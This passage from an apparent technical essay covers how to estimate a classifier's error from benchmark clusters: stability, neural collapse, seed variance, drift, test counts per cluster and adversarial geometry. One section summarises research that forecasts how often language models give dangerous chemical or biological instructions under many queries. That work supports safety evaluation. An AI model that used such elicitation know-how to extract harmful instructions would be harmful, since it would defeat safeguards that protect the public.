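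This instability is a useful warning, but running k-means from many starting points and keeping the best result removes much of it. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) note in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* that practitioners usually do this. They conclude that stability can't in general detect when there are too few clusters, and propose also requiring that there be no stable way to divide any cluster further. The merged cluster on the line fails this test, since it splits into the groups at 0 and 4 every time. An evaluator could apply the same test to each cluster in a benchmark and then compare the errors of the parts.

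Instability is more informative about where the borders lie. Let $B$ be the borders that the ideal algorithm would draw with unlimited data, and let $P(T_\gamma(B))$ be the share of inputs in a band of width $\gamma$ around them. If a sample's borders stay within $\gamma$ of $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{Instab}(K,n) \le 2\delta + P(T_\gamma(B))$$

With $\delta$ at 1% and 3% of inputs in the band, at most 5% of inputs should change cluster on average. High instability therefore suggests that the borders run through crowded regions, where a small change in the sample can give many inputs a different cluster's error rate. When there is a single best solution, instability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves it. Von Luxburg cautions that the usual interpretation of these results holds for around ten clusters but not for a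 hundred.

### With another network

Clusters in a network's representation also depend on the network's training, above all on the labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) continued to train image classifiers that already classified almost all their training images correctly. They found that the representations of each class contracted towards the class mean across three types of network and seven image datasets, and they called this neural collapse.

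One measure of it compares the spread within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between the class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$NC_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. For two classes on a line with means at −1 and 1, a within-class standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.125, and one of 0.05 gives 0.00125.

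The class means also spread out evenly around their common centre, until the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ten digits that is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees. The mean for 4 is then as far from the mean for 9 as from the mean for 0, although a 4 looks more like a 9.

A digit classifier trained this way should produce ten clusters in nearly every run. These clusters would pass a stability test, but only because the developer supplied ten labels. Crossed and uncrossed sevens could form separate clusters in the original images but a single cluster in the classifier's representation.

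In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how far labels determine the clusters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly splitting each class in two to make 20 labels. The representations first formed ten clusters, matching the real classes, and later in training contracted towards 20, matching the random labels. The clusters an evaluator found would therefore have depended on when the developer stopped training.

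Some of the original structure remained. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes into five pairs, such as cats with ships. The representations collapsed into five clusters, but each still contained two smaller ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier with these smaller clusters as labels, and it reached 93% accuracy on test images from the original ten classes. That is close to the accuracy of the same type of network trained on the real labels.

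Cats and ships are easy to tell apart, however, and when a network learned broad categories of similar things, its representations mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. The smaller clusters also appeared in two types of network but not in a third (VGG), and were clearer with some training settings than with others. So a subgroup may appear or vanish as a cluster for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's inputs.

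This may do little harm for the model under test because, by the argument behind George, a model has the same error rate on subclasses of a class that it represents identically. But another network might separate crabs from lobsters and do much worse on one of them. It is therefore risky to use clusters found with one model to estimate another model's error, even on the same inputs.

Most of this evidence concerns training images, but an evaluator clusters test inputs, and researchers disagree about how far collapse extends to those. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not appear on CIFAR-10 test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues had earlier seen test performance improve as collapse progressed, and Yang and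 colleagues cite a study by Galanti and others in which collapse extended to test images and to new classes.

Collapse also affects how well a network handles new classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better at detecting images from new classes (a correlation of 0.77) but less useful for learning to tell those classes apart (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space where a new input can stand out, but forming them discards details that the original labels didn't require. Harun and colleagues therefore use separate layers for the two tasks. An evaluator who wants to flag new inputs and then sort them into new clusters may need to do the same.

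### With another random seed

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines an algorithm's random choices, can produce different clusters. One response is to average over seeds. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) searched chest x-rays and photographs of skin lesions for subgroups on which a classifier did badly. They sorted the images into 15 subgroups using the classifier's predictions and a representation from CLIP, a general model of images and text. They repeated the sorting with different seeds and gave each image the average accuracy of the subgroups it was placed in.

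If an image lands in subgroups with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 85% in three clustering runs, its average is 65%. The evaluator can place a new image in subgroups from the same runs and average their accuracies, so the forecast doesn't depend on the boundaries from a single run. But if the subgroups vary a lot between seeds, averaging pulls the worst results towards the middle and may hide a serious weakness.

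On the chest x-rays, the method consistently found subgroups with less than 60% accuracy, while most subgroups had around 90%. Grouping patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex didn't reveal any subgroups with such low accuracy. Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images, produced similar gaps.

Bissoto and colleagues describe their results as robust across seeds, but they don't report how often two seeds put the same images together. Two encoders could also show the same gap while putting different images in the low-accuracy subgroup. The gap would then be enough to warn people that the model has a weakness, but not to look up its error on a particular kind of input.

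Such warnings seem possible with different types of network. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) grouped images by the regions that models relied on, including regions linked to misleading cues such as the background. Across five image collections and two types of network, they used these groups to find sets of images that contained a large share of a model's errors.

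A group found in one training run may not reappear in another, even if the underlying structure does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 96 random seeds of sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the subspaces they spanned did reappear, since two runs can learn different axes for the same plane. A group defined by a single unstable feature will therefore probably have no counterpart in another run. Defining the group by its position in the whole subspace makes a counterpart more likely.

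### At a later date

The inputs can change even when the network and the saved centres are fixed. Thomas and colleagues studied three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They embedded each document and averaged the embeddings for each year. The distance from the 2013 average grew almost every year. Within a single collection, it became about as large as the distance between two of the collections in 2013.

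The texts' embeddings moved, but their density changed little. For two of the embedding models, the average distance from a document to its tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than 10% of the distance that the yearly average embedding moved. Such a drift would gradually make saved cluster centres outdated, although clusters of similar density might still exist nearby.

However, an average position can't show what happened to individual clusters. Suppose two clusters sit at 0 and 10 on a line. If their shares change from 50% each to 30% and 70%, the average moves from 5 to 7 while both clusters stay where they are. The mixture formula can account for that change, but not for new kinds of text gradually replacing old ones within a cluster. Thomas and colleagues found that the mix of topics changed steadily, so changing shares probably explain at least part of the drift.

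To find out how much drift matters for error estimates, one study tested 13 open language models, six of them also in a version that reasons at length before answering (19 in total), on 12 collections of dated tasks, including patent classification and questions about the news. The study then used each model's scores from earlier periods to forecast that model's score in the next period. The forecasts became gradually less accurate as the scores they used got older.

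The usual practice is to pool all the test questions and ignore their dates. The table compares this practice with forecasts that use the dates, and gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Latest period only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
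| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest period reduced the error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. Exponential smoothing keeps older scores but gives them less weight. If $y_t$ is the latest score and $\hat y_t$ was the forecast for it, the next forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat y_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest score has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. This weighting worked better than the latest score alone for monthly scores but not for yearly ones, probably because a month contains fewer tests, so its score is noisier.

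Pooling can also favour the wrong model. On a task of classifying scientific papers, choosing by the pooled average meant picking Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to forecast, although the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B did best in ten of them. Llama had done better on older papers, which still dominated the average.

These results suggest that drift in the clusters weakens an error estimate gradually, so an error measured on last year's clusters is still somewhat useful for this year's inputs. Even the pooled average was only about three points off on average for the following year, and part of the remaining drift was predictable. But the largest errors grew faster than typical ones as the scores aged. The 90th percentile of the forecast errors was about 2.5 points higher with scores 48 months old than with scores one month old.

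The forecasts covered whole benchmarks, so they don't show that the error within a single cluster changes as smoothly. An evaluator could try to forecast each cluster's share and error separately, but would need tests with known dates in every cluster.

Estimates also become outdated much faster on some tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers keep updating, forecasts for the next month were off by 15.5 points when based on the pooled average and 8.5 points when based on the latest month. Models' exposure to some of the older problems in training may have contributed to this difference. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, forecasting from the latest month instead of the pooled average still reduced the error by 39%.

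Sudden changes are harder to forecast. The topics of the web text changed more sharply in 2017 than in any other year, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage and the number of websites in each collection doubled or tripled. An evaluator could not have predicted that decision from scores collected before 2017.

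## How densely each cluster must be tested

Even a cluster that reappears in every sample needs enough tests of its own. In the hypothetical benchmark, cluster D has 50 tests and 20 errors, a rate of 40%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 26% to 55%. It excludes any error rate that would produce 20 or more errors, or 20 or fewer, less than 2.5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval, from 21% to 59%.

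This uncertainty carries over to any forecast that relies on D. With a share $q_k$ of the inputs in use, a measured error $e_k$ and $n_k$ tests in each cluster, the variance of the mixture formula's forecast is roughly

$$\sum_k q_k^2\,\frac{e_k(1-e_k)}{n_k}$$

For the earlier mix, with 40% of inputs from D and 20% from each of the other clusters, the forecast was 19.2%. The formula gives a 95% margin of 5.5 percentage points. D accounts for 96% of the variance, so adding tests to A would hardly narrow the margin.

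The variance is lowest when $n_k$ is proportional to $q_k\sqrt{e_k(1-e_k)}$. Here that means 606 tests in D, 186 in C, 121 in B and 87 in A, which cuts the margin to 2.0 points with the same 1,000 tests. The evaluator must know the mix and the approximate error rates in advance, but a small pilot test could provide the error rates.

### When no test fails

The variance formula breaks down for a cluster without errors. It gives a variance of zero, as if the evaluator could be certain that the model never fails there. A better bound comes from asking how high the true error $e$ could be if the model passed all $n$ tests. The chance of passing them all is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

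$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no errors in 50 tests can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free tests, and doing this for each of 100 clusters takes about 300,000 tests.

Testing only the average error takes far fewer tests, since 3,000 error-free tests from the whole mix would show that the overall error rate is below 0.1%. But a cluster with 1% of the inputs could still have an error rate of almost 10%. The other 297,000 tests are needed for a forecast that holds for any mix of clusters in use.

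Even 300,000 tests may not be enough, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If every cluster had an error rate just above 0.1%, about five of the 100 would pass by luck. For 95% confidence in all 100 bounds at once, the evaluator can allow each a 0.05% chance of being wrong, which requires about 7,600 tests per cluster, or 760,000 in total.

A good model can also fail this check. If its true error rate in a cluster is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. If one error occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same bound.

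### Clusters that no test has reached

A benchmark may have missed some clusters completely. The evaluator can estimate how often new inputs will fall in one of them, provided the clusters have fixed definitions, such as the subjects in a library catalogue. (K-means won't do, because it assigns every input to a cluster it already has.)

Suppose 40 of 1,000 test inputs are each the only one in their cluster. If the evaluator sets aside one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 4% chance that its cluster is missing from the other 999. The chance that the next input falls in an unseen cluster is therefore about 4%.

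More formally, let $p_k$ be the probability of cluster $k$ and $N_1$ the number of clusters with exactly one hit among $n$ inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the probability that $n-1$ inputs miss cluster $k$ and the next one hits it. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which doesn't require knowing how many clusters exist. The unseen clusters could add 0 to 4 points to the overall error.

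The estimate fails under distribution shift because every $p_k$ belongs to the validated distribution. The share of inputs in unseen clusters can be higher in use, by up to the total variation distance between the validated distribution and the one in use. At a distance of 0.3, the 4% could become 34%. For example, a benchmark of handwritten digits contains each digit thousands of times, so its Good-Turing estimate for unseen characters is zero, even if the forms processed in use contain many letters.

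The evaluator can check for this problem by assigning unlabelled inputs from use to clusters and counting how many fall where there are no tests. If none of 300 do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of such inputs.

### Cells with one correct answer each

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, take the division into groups much further. They divide the input space into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label. The probability of a wrong answer is then

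$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the share of inputs in use that fall in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's error there. This is the mixture formula with cells instead of clusters. The letters $Op$ stand for operational profile, the software engineers' term for the distribution of inputs in use.

Their main example, from a Siemens Mobility challenge, is a classifier that labels points in a unit square. The two closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimated each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation. They estimated each cell's error by drawing random points in the cell and counting how often the classifier's answer differed from the cell's label.

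The method rests on six assumptions:

- The cells' errors and shares of use are independent unknowns.
- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the existing data are good enough to estimate it.
- The existing data are a random sample of the inputs in use.
- All inputs in a cell narrower than that distance have the same correct label.
- In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing.
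- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

A cell that contains labelled data gets its label from that data. If the labels in a cell conflict, Zhao and colleagues cautiously set its error to 100%. Many cells contain no data, because even 10,000 labelled points would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty. For an empty cell, the method uses the classifier to label random points and treats the most common label as correct.

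This makes the estimate circular. Suppose the correct label in an empty cell is 1, but the classifier answers 7 for 98% of the points there. The vote then treats 7 as the correct label, so the estimated error is 2% instead of 98%. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell gets an estimated error of zero.

The fifth assumption is meant to prevent this, and with two labels it does, because a classifier that beats guessing is right more than half the time. With ten labels, the classifier only has to be right more than 10% of the time. If it were right on 30% of a cell and gave the same wrong label to 60%, the wrong label would win the vote. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that voting fails in regions where the classifier does very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs there, but someone would first have to find those regions.

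The table compares their estimates with the ordinary test error. The average over cells counts every cell equally, while the last column weights cells by use.

| Data | Test error | Average over cells | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
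| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the sparse points, Zhao and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.83% at 97.5% confidence, yet the classifier got 8% of the test points wrong. If the data are a random sample of the inputs in use, the test error estimates the same quantity as $\lambda$, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the test set was tiny. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell errors to the classifiers' robustness to small input changes. The voting probably also contributed, since it hides errors in empty cells. The gap is much smaller for the dense points, as we would expect if empty cells were the cause.

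### The number of cells

With ten variables instead of two, there would be $250^{10}$ cells of the same width, or about $9.5 \times 10^{23}$. A million labelled inputs could fill at most about one in $10^{18}$ of them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range into only two bins, dark and light, gives $2^{784}$ cells, a number with 237 digits.

Most of these cells correspond to meaningless images that nobody will ever submit, so an evaluator doesn't need to test them all. But the cells are so small that almost every real image in the test set would be the only one in its cell, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next image falls in an untested cell would be close to 100%. Wider cells would each contain more test images, but they would also mix images with different correct labels.

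For the image experiments in the table, Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this compressed space into cells. They tested only the cells with the highest estimated use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. This amounts to about 20 hours of computing for MNIST, at 0.43 seconds per cell, and 43 hours for CIFAR-10, at 6.74 seconds per cell.

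The resulting estimates are higher than the test errors, partly because the method tests slightly altered copies of images as well as natural ones. They have no confidence bounds because Zhao and colleagues left out the variance for images. An evaluator could conservatively treat the untested cells as complete failures, but the resulting bound is useful only if the tested cells cover nearly all use. If they covered 90% of it, the bound would be at least 10%.

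### Whether new inputs lie among the old ones

The same growth with dimension affects the idea that a model is safe to use "inside" its training data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation otherwise. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

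One theorem concerns points drawn uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of $N$ others unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and colleagues took 512-number representations of images from a network trained on ImageNet, kept a random selection of the numbers, and counted how many test images fell inside the training images' hull.

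| Images | 10 numbers kept | 20 kept | 30 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

When each image was represented by only 30 of its 512 numbers, the hull of a million ImageNet training images contained just 1% of the test images. Yet networks classify test images outside the hull well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying inside it is a poor indicator of accuracy. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites their argument as a reason why restricting a model to the hull may be too conservative, and discusses an enlarged hull.

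If nearly all test inputs lie outside the hull, the benchmark's error estimate still applies to further inputs from the same distribution, because the evaluator measured it mostly on inputs outside the hull. But the hull would work poorly as a novelty detector, because it would reject almost every input, including those on which the evaluator measured the error.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull gives a different answer when measured in the right space. Suppose all inputs lie on the curve $(t, t^2)$, and the training inputs are at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. An input at $t = 0.5$ is halfway between them in $t$, but in the plane it is at (0.5, 0.25), which lies outside the hull, the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

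To look for such a curve in real networks, he trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used an autoencoder to compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. He then rebuilt them from the compressed version and ran the rest of the network on the result. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In these smaller spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images.

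He also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers more reliably than hull membership did. With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images were inside the hull, which let him compare the two. Images far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, while images just outside it but near a training image were usually classified correctly. The main exception was a group of networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, for which some of the distance measures gave different results.

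### Density and accuracy

Distance to one neighbour does not measure how many neighbours are nearby. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, studied the density of training inputs in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero unless their input is positive. Inputs that switch the same units on and off form a region. Hoeffding's inequality could bound the error in each region from the number of training inputs there, but in deep networks most test inputs fall in regions with no training inputs, where the bound is infinite.

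Ji and colleagues solve this problem of empty cells by borrowing evidence from similar patterns. A training input whose pattern differs from the new one in $b$ units gets the weight $e^{-b^2/(2\rho^2)}$. With $\rho = 2$, a difference of two units gives a weight of 0.61 and a difference of six gives 0.01. The sum of these weights, suitably scaled, is the density $P(h)$ around pattern $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected smoothed error is at most

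$$\hat R^*(h) + \frac{1}{P(h)}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\hat R^*(h)$ is the error on the $N$ training inputs, weighted toward similar patterns. The second term grows as the density falls.

The bound covers an average over neighbouring regions, and the error in the region itself can differ from that average. The bound is also very loose, so Ji and colleagues use its logarithm to rank inputs by reliability, not as an error rate. On CIFAR-10, the ranking separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.91 for one type of network and 0.89 for another. After they discarded the least reliable images, accuracy on the rest was 98–99%, averaged over different cutoffs, compared with 91–92% on all images.

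The entropy of the network's output probabilities did just as well on these images (0.91 and 0.89) and is easier to calculate. Density had a clearer advantage on inputs from other sources. For one CIFAR-10 network, it distinguished photographs of house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for entropy. Density therefore predicts accuracy, but the network's confidence already contains much of the same information.

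*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from local point density for environmental maps. This measure, which the CAST package adds to the area of applicability, counts the training samples within the threshold distance.

The researchers created an artificial variable across Europe and trained random forests on 100 samples, placed either at random locations or in ten tight groups. They used the cross-validation errors to fit one curve relating error to the dissimilarity index and another relating it to the count. They then compared the errors each curve predicted with the true errors inside the area.

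| Samples | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area | Variation in error explained by dissimilarity | Variation explained by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.054 | 0.044 | 57% | 74% |
| In groups | 0.105 | 0.078 | 40% | 71% |

Inside the area, errors were above the cross-validation estimate where counts of similar samples were low, and well below it where counts were high. On a real map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon looked safe when judged by dissimilarity but had few similar samples. The true errors there are unknown, so the map can't show which measure was right.

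These simulations favour the count because the artificial variable depended closely on the climate, as it did in Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, which favoured the dissimilarity index. Schumacher and colleagues add that one sample may be enough where the value being predicted hardly changes from place to place, but that even many samples can't guarantee a good prediction where the relationship is ambiguous.

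Bonnasse-Gahot, Ji and Schumacher all measured closeness to training inputs, which affects the size of the error. The number of nearby test inputs affects how precisely an evaluator can measure that error. Training and test inputs tend to be sparse in the same places, so clusters with few test inputs often have a high error, as cluster D does.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

For some failures, no feasible number of tests is enough. A language model may answer billions of queries a day, while a typical safety evaluation has hundreds or thousands. After 1,000 queries without a failure, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 300 failures per 100,000 queries.

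In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by using its elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Two queries that both produced refusals in a test may therefore have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest probabilities indicate how close the model is to failing.

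Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, suggests that under fairly general conditions $-\ln Q(n)$ may follow a power law in $n$. If so, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The power of ten has halved from −8 to −4, so it should keep halving with each tenfold increase, giving $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

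Jones and colleagues fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set. They tested it on machine-written queries asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling answers but only approximates the chance that the model gives useful instructions.

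One method uses 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Overall, they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of only the highest.

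These forecasts are rough, with an average error across all settings of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but it is far less precise than an ordinary error estimate. Fitting only ten queries also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries were in the evaluation set.

The method extends an estimate to many more queries, but only from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and the attackers in their misuse tests don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release could partly correct for differences between evaluation and use, but not for changes over time. If users later discover a more effective kind of query, the ten highest probabilities from the old evaluation can't predict how often it will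 work.

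## Uneven errors inside a well-tested cluster

In the hypothetical benchmark, the model got 10 of 500 tests wrong in cluster A, so the average error in A is between about 1% and 4%, with 95% confidence. The fifth premise of the argument from resemblance applies this average to each input in A. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same input is either right or wrong about it, so a 2% risk for one input can only mean that the model gets about 2% of the inputs near it wrong. That share may be much higher around some inputs, and an error may lie very close to an input that the model gets right.

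### Clean classes and a faulty boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attacked a network that classified 93.81% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. After ten small steps, each in a direction that increased the network's loss, accuracy had fallen to 0.00%.

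This could happen if the classes nearly touched, so that a tiny change really did turn a cat into a dog. Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart:

$$\text{dist}(x, x') \ge 2r \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } x' \text{ have different correct labels}$$

They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, and left out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

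| Images | Usual size of an attack | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| A subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The gap between classes is at least three times the size of the attack, so an ideal classifier could resist it. Suppose a classifier gives every input the label of the nearest class. A CIFAR-10 cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. After an attack of size 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from the rest, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Nobody can build this classifier, because that would require knowing every possible image of each class. But it shows that a classifier can give the correct labels and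 still resist the attack, so the network's errors come from the boundary it learned.

The measurements cover only the images in these collections. Yang and colleagues accept that closer pairs may exist but expect them to be rare. By contrast, *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured 13 data sets and found that five contain examples with very similar features but different labels. Zhao and colleagues' cell model, which gives each small cell a single correct label, would fail on such data.

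Well-separated classes also aren't necessarily compact. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an input can be closer to an input from another class than to any other from its own, even when the classes are well separated.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The model has to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Points come from each sphere equally often. Checking whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 solves the task perfectly.

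A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on the inner sphere is below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

They then searched for errors by starting from a random point on the inner sphere and taking small steps that increased the network's loss. They moved the point back onto the sphere after each step, so every point they tested was a legitimate input with the same correct answer. On average, they found an error only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

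A density-based novelty score can't flag these errors, because every point on the inner sphere is equally common. Dense testing doesn't help much either. Among 10 million random test points on the inner sphere, the one nearest to a new input would normally be about 1.2 away, roughly seven times as far as the nearest error.

### Why an error is so close

Gilmer and colleagues prove that any model with a small but fixed error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. The argument has four steps:

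1. To keep errors as far as possible from typical points, a model would have to gather them all in a cap, the part of the sphere above a certain height.
2. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/500 on average. The height of a random point therefore roughly follows a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$.
3. A cap with 0.1% of the points starts 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, at a height of about 0.14.
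4. Most points are close to height 0, so they are only about 0.14 from the cap.

In general, if $\mu(E)$ is the share of points in the error region $E$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations.

Two random points on the sphere are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so they are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, ten times the distance to the error region. Intuition from three dimensions is misleading here, because on an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 0.1% of the surface is a small patch around the pole, about 1.3 away from a random point on average.

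Making the model more accurate moves its errors away very slowly. Cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million raises the limit on their distance only from 0.14 to 0.23.

The bound doesn't apply to a model with no errors, and some models for this task have none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose formula suits spheres, and it learned a perfect solution from 50 million training points. With only 1 million, it made no errors on 20 million test points but still wasn't perfect, because most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

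Real images also leave more room than the spheres do to move errors farther from the data. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The network's errors are therefore much closer than its error rate requires, and better training could in principle move them farther away.

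### Random and selected inputs

The forecast of almost no errors is correct for random points on the spheres, but it fails when someone chooses inputs based on how the model answers them. In the notation for the area of applicability, the chosen inputs are still in region $A$, but their density $q(x|A)$ is concentrated on the errors.

An optimiser can do this by accident, without any adversary. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to screen 10,000 materials, of which 10 have the property it wants. The model selects all 10, but it also misclassifies 2% of the others and so selects about 200 unsuitable materials. Its error rate is 2%, as forecast, but about 95% of the materials the laboratory then makes are unsuitable.

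A user who keeps trying has a similar effect. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a wrong answer, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A user who stops at the first answer they like may well stop at a wrong one.

You can't tell from a test score where a model's errors are. Models with equal scores can therefore differ in how easily someone finds an error, just as they can differ under distribution shift.

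### Rewording a question

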